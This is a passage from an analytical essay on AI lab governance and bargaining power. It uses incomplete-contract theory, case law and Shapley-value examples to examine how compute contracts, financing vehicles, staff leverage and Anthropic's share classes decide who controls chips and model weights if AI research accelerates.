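Now suppose that either side can cancel and compute becomes scarce. Without an agreement, the owner could get 5 a month for the chips elsewhere, while the lab could earn only 1 a month with whatever replacement it found. Agreement is worth 9 a month, 3 more than these fallbacks combined. If they split that gain equally, the rent more than doubles, to 6.5, and the lab keeps 2.5.

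If compute becomes plentiful instead, the owner might get only 1 elsewhere, and the lab could rent equivalent chips for 1.5 and keep 7.5. The gain from agreement is then 0.5, and the rent falls to 1.25.

In November 2026 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya described the first case on a podcast. He said that in a data-centre shortage, SpaceX could cancel Anthropic's contract and offer a new one at two to three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, since SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Musk is right about the clause, but a takeoff would probably cause a shortage, because AI systems that do research need chips.

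A landlord with its own AI lab may value its chips more than any rent a rival can offer, unlike an ordinary landlord, which wants the highest rent. Suppose SpaceX values the chips at 8.5 a month for its own models, partly because Anthropic would fall behind without them. Anthropic would pay at most 8 to keep them, since it could earn 1 without them. No rent suits both companies, so SpaceX takes the chips. This raises the two companies' combined gain, but the calculation leaves out Anthropic's customers and anyone else who cares which lab is ahead.

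Musk promised in July not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic presumably cannot enforce that promise, so the promise does little to improve Anthropic's fallback position.

SpaceX would also lose something by cancelling, because it makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). A single customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter. Google pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). If both left during a glut, SpaceX would have many idle chips, though in a shortage it could probably replace them as easily as its lawyers claimed.

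### Redirecting compute without cancelling

An owner can also favour its own lab by deciding who gets new chips. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports that SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September and that Musk was confident of adding about 10 gigawatts in 2027. Unless a contract already promises the new capacity to a customer, SpaceX can give all of it to Grok, and a tenant could then fall far behind even if it kept every chip it rents.

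Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). These companies are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors.

The best public evidence on the terms of such partnerships is a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator that can compel companies to hand over documents. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using documents from up to September 2024. The cloud companies had a share of the labs' revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to advise the labs and exclusive or preferential treatment. At least one received advance notice of important decisions. One lab could not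 release a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud. The labs also had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

The labs got discounts and technical support in return, and Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. These are specific rights, so they do not help a lab that needs something its contract does not cover.

The documents also show that one cloud company saw little risk in building infrastructure for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally. Microsoft's Satya Nadella made a similar point publicly in 2023 about what would happen if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The partnerships also gave cloud companies information about the labs' finances and future infrastructure needs, and a supplier that knows how badly a lab needs more chips can bargain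 harder over them.

### Breaking the contract and paying damages

An owner with no right to cancel can still break the contract. Courts in the United States and England generally aim to leave the tenant as well off as if the owner had kept the contract, not to punish the owner. A tenant that rents replacement chips can usually recover the extra cost. It can also claim other losses if they were foreseeable when it signed and it can prove them with reasonable certainty.

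A takeoff that raised the price of compute would raise these damages too, as long as replacements were available. The owner would then gain from a breach only if its own use of the chips was worth more than the new market price. Economists call such a breach efficient, because the chips go to whoever values them most and the tenant is fully compensated.

The argument fails when nobody has spare chips. The lab's loss is then whatever it would have earned or discovered with the compute it lost, and a court may refuse to estimate the value of a model the lab never trained. Many commercial contracts also exclude lost profits and cap total damages, often at about a year's fees.

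Suppose a lab rents chips for 3 a month and the contract has a year left. A takeoff makes the chips worth 25 a month to the lab and 20 to the owner, and the lab cannot replace them. If the owner takes them back, the lab loses 22 a month, or 264 over the year, and the owner gains 17 a month, or 204. If a court would award the full 264, the owner keeps to the contract. If the contract caps damages at a year's rent, which is 36, the owner gains 168 by breaking it, even though the chips are worth more to the lab.

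The two sides would have good reason to renegotiate before that happened. Without a deal, the owner would get 204, which is the 240 from using the chips minus 36 in damages, and the lab would get the 36. The chips are worth 300 to the lab over the year, so a deal adds 60. Splitting that gain equally gives the owner 234 and the lab 66, and raises the rent from 3 to 19.5 a month. The cap in effect lets the owner cancel a fixed contract for a fee of 36.

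A court may enforce a damages cap even when a compute owner breaks its contract on purpose. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier had abandoned a contract whose damages cap did not apply to "willful acts". New York's highest court upheld the cap anyway, holding that the exception covered truly harmful conduct but not a deliberate breach for financial gain. A lab that wants protection therefore needs a contract that explicitly excludes a refusal to supply from the cap.

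Other customers might also stop trusting an owner that broke a contract. Losing that trust would matter much more to an owner that wants to keep renting out compute than to one that expects to need all its chips for its own AI.

### When would a court order performance?

A lab in a takeoff would probably want the chips more than damages. Courts can order a party to perform its contract, but normally only if money would be an inadequate remedy, as it can be in a shortage. In *Sky Petroleum v. VIP Petroleum* (1974), during an oil crisis, an English judge temporarily stopped a supplier from cutting off a company that ran filling stations and had little prospect of finding petrol elsewhere.

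*Laclede Gas v. Amoco Oil* (1975) is closer to a long-term compute contract. A US appeals court decided that Amoco had to keep supplying propane to a gas utility. The utility probably could not find another supplier willing to sign a long-term contract, even though it could buy propane on the market. A lab could make the same argument about a large cluster of connected chips, even if individual chips were on sale.

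A judge might refuse, however, because running a cluster takes continual cooperation between the owner's engineers and the lab's, and courts are reluctant to supervise complicated work. If the contract leaves important details vague, the judge may also have nothing definite to enforce. An order cannot give the lab more than its contract does. A court could make SpaceX keep the chips running until the notice period ended, but would have no basis for making it continue after that or hand over newly built capacity.

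Timing could be decisive because a full trial can take years. The lab would have to persuade a judge to issue a preliminary order within days or weeks, by showing that it would probably win and would suffer harm that money could not repair. Until then, the owner physically controls the machines. A contract can state that money would not be an adequate remedy, which helps the lab's case but does not bind the court.

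### Several suppliers

Hart's power plant could protect itself by locating between several mines, and Anthropic has similarly spread its purchases across several suppliers. The table combines figures from the prospectus amendment that Sean describes with cancellation terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Agreed spending | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave early |
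|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | After such a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from January or March 2027 (SpaceX can leave too) |

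Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more Google TPU chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. The October prospectus put its total commitments as high as $750 billion, including chip leases (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). An amendment on 10 November reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). These totals overstate what Anthropic is certain to owe because they include the SpaceX agreements that either side can cancel.

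Having several suppliers protects a lab well against trouble at one of them, such as a dispute, a fire or a late delivery, but much less against a takeoff, which would raise the value of every supplier's chips at the same time. All four of Anthropic's suppliers in the table also develop their own AI models, so they might all want their chips back at once.

OpenAI has diversified its cloud providers too. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider from 2019, but in November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon expanded that agreement by $100 billion over eight years, and OpenAI committed to using about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. The deal gives OpenAI a better fallback in any dispute with Microsoft. But Amazon now supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in a shortage it would decide which of them got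 any capacity it had not already promised.

### Software, prepayment and ownership

A lab can use a second supplier only if its models run on that supplier's chips. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. According to its prospectus, this took "years of significant investment". In the theory's terms, the software improves the lab's fallback against every supplier. Work on one supplier's hardware can weaken that fallback. Anthropic has helped Amazon design Trainium, and the more it tailors its models to that chip, the more it loses if it has to switch to another.

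Prepayment gives a lab limited protection because money already paid no longer gives the supplier a reason to cooperate. A lab that pays monthly can stop paying if the chips stop working, but one that has paid for five years in advance has to sue for a refund. A supplier is more willing to build a data centre if it knows the customer will pay, and Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity. These minimum payments are safer for Anthropic than cash in advance because they mostly fall due as the suppliers deliver.

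Suppliers that own part of a lab have some reason to keep it in business. Google and Amazon both hold shares in Anthropic, though Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by strategic partners. Both have also offered further financing, some of which depends on the compute agreements. Amazon's remaining $15 billion, for example, becomes available in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A dispute over chips could therefore reduce Anthropic's financing when it most needed money to buy chips elsewhere.

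Owning the chips would give a lab the residual control rights over them, but chips also need a building and power, and whoever controls those can still hold up the lab. Anthropic is moving partway towards ownership with its Anthropic Direct programme. Its partners obtain the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic will still be a tenant, but it may depend less on competitors.

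### If the chips belong to a financing vehicle

A lab may also rent chips from a company that is not trying to build AI. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and has offered it credit to pay the rent, with potential financing of $42 billion.

Other deals use a financing vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own and lease chips. xAI was arranging one in October 2025, before SpaceX bought it. Investors were to put about $7.5 billion into the vehicle, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and lenders were to provide up to $12.5 billion. The vehicle would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years to use at Colossus II, and the rent would repay the lenders. The chips, rather than xAI's assets, would secure the loans.

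When a lab leases chips from a special-purpose vehicle, the lab has the specific rights in its lease and the vehicle, as owner, has the residual rights. But the vehicle has usually pledged the chips to its lenders and promised not to sell them or change the lease without the lenders' permission. The lenders typically act through an agent, who takes instructions from those owed most of the money.

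If the lab stops paying rent, the vehicle that leases it the chips can generally end the lease and rent them to someone else, and the loan agreement often lets the lenders direct that choice. The lenders want repayment, so they may accept the highest offer even if it comes from a rival lab. Or they may prefer to give the lab more time, since removing thousands of chips from a working data centre is slow and expensive.

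The vehicle can also default on its loan even while the lab pays its rent on time, and the lenders can then seize the chips and sell them. The lab is safest if the lenders have signed a non-disturbance agreement, which is a promise to respect the lease.

A takeoff would change who gains from a default. If the chips became worth far more than the debt, the lenders would recover only what they were owed from a sale, and the surplus would go to the vehicle and ultimately to its investors. Those investors would be bound by a lease at an old, low rent, so they would have a strong reason to look for any breach that let them end it, such as a late financial report, and then demand a higher rent.

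A lab that rents chips from another tenant could also lose them because of that tenant's disputes. Forlini describes the chips that Anthropic uses at SpaceX as SpaceX's own. If a financing vehicle owned some of them instead, Anthropic could lose those chips in a dispute between SpaceX and its lenders, even if Anthropic had paid every bill.

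## How much control do staff have, and what remains once AI does the research?

Staff can have power over a lab without a vote or any contractual right, because they can leave and take what they know with them. A lender can seize a lab's chips and a partner can keep a copy of its weights, but nobody can force its researchers to stay. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to make the board reinstate the chief executive it had just fired.

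### The board's right to fire Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive because it had concluded that he was not consistently candid with it. The vote was 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement (2023) called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The board therefore had the right to choose who ran the company and, through that person, to decide what happened to its weights and code.

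Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on the board. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit and found that Microsoft had approval rights over "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change to OpenAI's structure. The examples don't include firing the chief executive. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about Sam Altman's firing only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out.

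By the next evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary where Altman and his colleagues could work. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had yet to receive. That is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, and nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

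By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees" (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever also signed, although he was one of the four directors who had fired Altman.

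The next day the board gave in, and most of those directors left. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Helen Toner, another of the four, testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

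The board never lost its legal rights. Bret Taylor, who now chairs it, testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. GeekWire reports that Nadella had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, but testified that the board could have ignored him. The staff had no right to choose a chief executive. Their threat to quit worked because the board might have had almost no company left to govern if it had insisted on its choice.

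Money may have mattered as much as loyalty. Staff owned shares in OpenAI, and some investors considered valuing their own holdings at zero after the firing, as the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) recounts. Three months later, employees could sell their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Anyone who left would have put that wealth at risk, so their threat to leave was much easier to believe once Microsoft was ready to make up the loss. Nobody carried it out, so it remains unknown how many would have left.

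### The assets that would have stayed behind

If the staff had left, OpenAI would have kept its weights, code, customers and contracts, along with the 23 employees who had not signed. It could perhaps have kept ChatGPT running for a while. But the chips belonged to Microsoft, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers.

The Fisher brothers could not lead their workers away from General Motors because the workers needed the factory. OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft and use much the same chips. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and a right to its "know-how". In an interview that November, quoted by Windows Central, Nadella claimed that Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation, not just to serve the products". No court tested the claim. Still, the staff could probably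 have resumed their work much sooner at Microsoft than at Google, which had no licence to OpenAI's models and might have faced a lawsuit over trade secrets.

California law also left them free to leave. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain people from practising a lawful profession. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court held that the ban covers even narrow non-compete agreements between employers and employees. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since January 2024 the ban has also covered agreements that employees signed in other states.

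A researcher who leaves a lab still cannot legally take its files or use its trade secrets. In some American states, an employer can ask a court to block a former employee's new job by arguing that the employee would inevitably disclose secrets there. California's courts reject that argument. English courts enforce a non-compete agreement if its length and scope are reasonable, so a lab in London may be able to keep a researcher away from its rivals for months. During a takeoff, much of what the researcher knew could be out of date by the end of that period.

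One person's departure is a far weaker threat than a mass resignation. OpenAI continued operating after Sutskever left in May 2024. It soon disbanded its team studying how to control very powerful AI, although he considered that team's work the most important for the long term.

### Access without ownership

Staff can also gain power from working with an asset that someone else owns. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales make this argument in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), where access means the ability to use or work with a critical resource. A person with access can learn skills that are valuable when combined with the resource and can later withhold those skills, even though access gives them no residual control right.

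Rajan and Zingales argue that access can encourage this kind of investment better than ownership does. An owner has power over an asset even if she never learns to use it well, whereas an employee with access gains power only by becoming useful. Ownership can even discourage specialisation, because an owner who adapts the asset closely to her present partners would gain less from taking it to outsiders.

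A lab's critical resources include its unreleased models, its large clusters and its records of past training runs. A researcher who works with them for a year learns which experiments failed and why, much of which nobody writes down. The lab decides who gets this access. Each person is easier to replace if many have it, but a lab that limits it to very few may be unable to train a model without them.

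Besides a licence, Microsoft negotiated the right to place its own employees inside OpenAI, at first 20 full-time and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge. Employees who had watched OpenAI train a model could bring back some of the knowledge that the weights do not contain.

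A lab can also give its AI systems access to the same records. An AI system that learns from them may become as useful as an experienced researcher, but it cannot resign and take the knowledge to a competitor. Whoever controls its weights and the chips it runs on controls that knowledge too.

### When AI learns what people know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig study the economics of this transfer. In their example, café managers should own their cafés as long as nobody else can have their local knowledge. Once AI lets headquarters own that knowledge too, the best arrangement depends on two numbers.

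The first number, λ, is the coordination multiplier. It measures how many times more a manager's investment yields when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one, and it is at least 1. The second, α, measures local autonomy. It is the fraction of the return on an investment that a manager could obtain alone with one café, compared with working with headquarters and that café. It lies between 0 and 1. Central ownership creates more value if

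λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 in 1 + 3α comes from the Shapley value, which averages over the six orders in which headquarters and two managers can join. In three of them, a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what he could achieve alone. In one, he arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. Write v for the return on his investment when he works with headquarters and one café. Across these four orders, local ownership gives him v/6 + αv/2 and central ownership gives him λv/6. Central ownership gives him more if λ exceeds 1 + 3α, since the remaining two orders give him the same under either arrangement. Headquarters has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so if the condition holds, central ownership strengthens everyone's incentives.

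Coordination would have to raise the return by more than 60 percent if a manager could obtain a fifth of it alone, and more than quadruple it if he could obtain all of it alone. Central ownership can still be better when coordination doesn't raise the return that much, for example because headquarters' own investment matters most.

AI can also let headquarters coordinate more cafés. With ten managers and α at one fifth, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can coordinate only five cafés, but 1.24 is enough if it can coordinate all ten.

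Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by the early 1990s its central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest firms' share of US retail has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Other researchers have found that firms investing more in information technology grow larger.

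The Mrs. Fields system is only one case, but it is better evidence than the growth of large retailers because it took over specific decisions. The growth of large retailers has many possible causes, and a concentrated industry can still leave decisions to local managers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why control might stay local. People may remain better at judging rare cases, such as unusual medical scans, for which AI has little data. Distance can matter even if AI makes every decision, since a radio signal takes minutes to reach a rover on Mars. AI systems will face situations that their contracts do not cover, so a local system may need the right to decide. Laws may require a human decision, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot. In turbulent periods, quick local reactions may be worth more than coordination. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect much more centralisation,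 and note that a permanent human advantage would contradict their assumption that AI can do all cognitive work.

The model describes managers and a headquarters, not AI labs. In a lab, α is probably low for most researchers because one person with a copy of the weights could do little without a large cluster. λ is probably high because hundreds of people's work has to fit into the same training run. The model's condition would then favour central ownership as soon as the lab could capture what its researchers know. But that condition concerns the total value created, and the researchers' own share could still shrink.

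### Dividing 100 among staff, weights and compute

Suppose a lab's staff, the owner of its weights and the owner of its compute together produce 100. Without the staff, the two owners produce *a*, because existing models keep earning money and AI does some of the research. Any other combination of the three produces nothing. The numbers are illustrative, and the example leaves out the possibility that staff could train new weights from scratch.

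The Shapley value again averages over six orders of joining. The staff add 100 − *a* in the two orders where they join last and nothing in the other four. An owner adds 100 in the two orders where it joins last and *a* in the one order where it joins second, after the other owner.

Staff: (100 − *a*)/3

Each owner: 100/3 + *a*/6

| *a* | Staff | Each of two owners | Staff, if one party owns both assets | Owner of both assets |
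|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| 50 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 25 | 75 |
| 90 | 3.3 | 48.3 | 5 | 95 |

As AI takes over the work, the staff's share falls from 30 to 3.3 out of 100, although their legal rights do not change. The owners of the weights and compute keep *a*, the amount they can produce without the staff. The other 100 − *a* requires everyone's consent, and the parties split it equally. The staff therefore get a third of it if the weights and compute have separate owners, and half if one party owns both.

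The owners lose some bargaining power by merging. When *a* is 10, they receive 70 in total as separate companies and 55 as one. When *a* is 90, the difference is less than 2. If this loss made a weights owner reluctant to merge with its compute supplier, it would be much less reluctant once AI did most of the research.

The calculation treats the staff as a single party, as they nearly were in 2023, when 747 of 770 employees signed the same letter. Suppose instead that they split into two rival groups, either of which could do all the work. With *a* at 10 and separate owners, each group would get 7.5, for a total of 15 instead of 30. A lab can therefore weaken its staff's bargaining position, even without using AI, by making sure that no team is irreplaceable.

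The same formula describes OpenAI's crisis, but with the board as the party the others could do without. Suppose the staff and Microsoft could have produced 80 together, using Microsoft's chips and its licensed copy of the technology, and no other pair could have produced anything. The board's share would be (100 − 80)/3, or 6.7, and the staff and Microsoft would get 46.7 each. If Microsoft had had no licence and the staff could have produced nothing there, each party would get 33.3. If the board had also owned the chips, and there had been no copy of the weights elsewhere, it would have split the 100 equally with the staff. The figure of 80 is a guess, but the comparison suggests that the board was weak because the staff could get the assets they needed without it.

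### How much research can AI do without people?

Evidence that AI speeds up research does not by itself show that *a* has risen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined research at Anthropic in October 2026. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

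Anthropic still had its researchers while progress accelerated. If AI makes them twice as productive but can do little without them, the total in the example rises from 100 to 200 while *a* stays at 10, and the staff's share rises from 30 to 63.3. AI can therefore strengthen researchers' bargaining position as long as it cannot replace them.

A test by the research group Epoch AI comes closer to measuring *a*, because the AI worked alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI's best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time for experiments. The test covered only one research problem, so the result does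 not mean that AI can do 15 percent of research in general.

AI does much better on shorter, well-defined work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on the use of agents by the company's own researchers. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. If nobody corrected its mistakes, an agent with a 46 percent chance of completing each research task would finish only about 2 percent of projects that needed five in a row, so one person who catches the failures can make a large difference.

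Judgement remains a weakness too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Training them intensively to choose a research direction is harder, because a researcher may not learn for months whether the choice was good.

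These results suggest that *a* is still closer to 10 than to 90 for building the next generation of models. It is higher for selling existing models, which takes far fewer people, but income from them would fall as competitors released better ones. A lab could therefore do without its researchers for a month much more easily than for two years. Labs also use unreleased models internally, so tests of public models may understate what AI can already do inside labs.

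The estimate could soon be out of date. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, and in its original results the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate it would grow eightfold in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are still improving fast. AI may get better at checkable tasks without improving as much in judgement. But if judgement is the last thing AI lacks, *a* could stay low for a long time and then rise very quickly, because a project with one missing step may be worth little until AI can supply it.

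Researchers are working to bring that about. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves its successors, and that the company warns investors it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The researchers might still gain financially. If automation raised the total from 100 to 1,000 and *a* from 10 to 900, the staff would get 33.3 instead of 30, but their fraction of the total would fall from 30 percent to about 3 percent. Shares in the lab could bring them much more, but would not restore their ability to stop the lab by walking out. Voting stock can, however, give employees a say whether or not the lab still needs their work.

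Automation may also leave a few people with more power than any researcher has now. Suppose AI replaces all but ten of 770 staff, *a* rises to 40, and the ten are still essential for the remaining 60. The ten share 20, or 2 each, whereas 770 people sharing 30 receive about 0.04 each. Ten people can also agree on a demand more easily than 770 can, and the lab can more easily offer each of them enough to stay.

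## Who decides for the company that owns the weights, and who can overrule it?

A lab's weights belong to a company, whose founders, directors, investors and staff may want different things. The worked examples so far have simplified this by treating the lab as one person who decides how to use the weights. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors, but the founders can apparently overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The US government can overrule all of them on some questions, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

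The company owns the weights, while its shareholders own shares, which usually let them vote for directors, who appoint and oversee the managers. When a partnership agreement does not cover a particular use of the weights, the company holds the residual control right, and its charter determines who exercises that right. The charter is also an incomplete contract, so it matters who can amend it.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

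Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that this legal form changes much, because directors of ordinary Delaware companies already have wide discretion to consider safety and courts rarely second-guess them. The choice of directors therefore probably matters more than the list of interests they must balance.

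Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus divides votes and profits among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
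| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders have enough votes to decide the general vote by themselves, so public investors cannot elect anyone the founders oppose.

The share of votes held by Anthropic's founders is far larger than their share of the stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. The seven founders therefore own roughly a tenth of it. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent but have no general vote. Their influence comes from contracts, including those for Anthropic's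 compute.

A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote their special share. If they cannot, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Four founders, with about 6 percent of the stock, can therefore decide a general vote, and if only three founders remained, two would be enough. The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

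The trust has no owners or shareholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. It has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant in November. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Anthropic designed the arrangement to keep them free of any financial interest in the company.

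### Who can change whose powers?

Before the stock market listing, Anthropic's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). But AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* recounts that Anthropic had earlier described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) also reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Both accounts can be true if, as loops inferred, the power was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

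The October prospectus appears to let the founders and employees override the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their special share lasts, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. The employees' Class E shares carry votes only on certain matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections. A month before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

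If Mowshowitz is right, the employees are the trust's main protection against the founders, though perhaps a weak one, since the founders run the company that employs them. OpenAI's staff had to threaten resignation to overrule their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff could help the founders defeat the trust just by voting.

The trust has less power over the founders. It can elect four of the seven directors, who could outvote the other three and could normally dismiss the chief executive, but dismissing him would not by itself cancel the founders' share. The trust also has this majority only when it fills all four seats. In early October one had been empty since May, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie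 unless he had a conflict of interest.

Anthropic completed the listing on 20 November (Anthropic 2026). Under the final prospectus, the trust still elects four directors and the general vote elects three, although Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. No later amendment to the charter has been reported.

The balance will shift if the founders leave. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share is gone. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A new majority of shareholders would need several elections to replace all the directors it was entitled to choose. This would slow down both a hostile buyer and shareholders with good reason to want a change.

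Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. It would have to act through its directors, because the prospectus explicitly denies trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. The charter in force in early October also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. Of the trust's known rights, this one bears most directly on the weights, but it doesn't let the trust veto a transfer. Notice helps only if the trustees can judge the transfer and persuade or replace directors in time.

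After OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company and could appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's safety committee could also halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had made such safeguards a condition of allowing the restructuring, so OpenAI cannot remove them by a vote alone. However, almost the same people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards at first, so one was unlikely to overrule the other. A critic whom Fortune interviewed expected OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for changes if the structure hindered a stock market listing.

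### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

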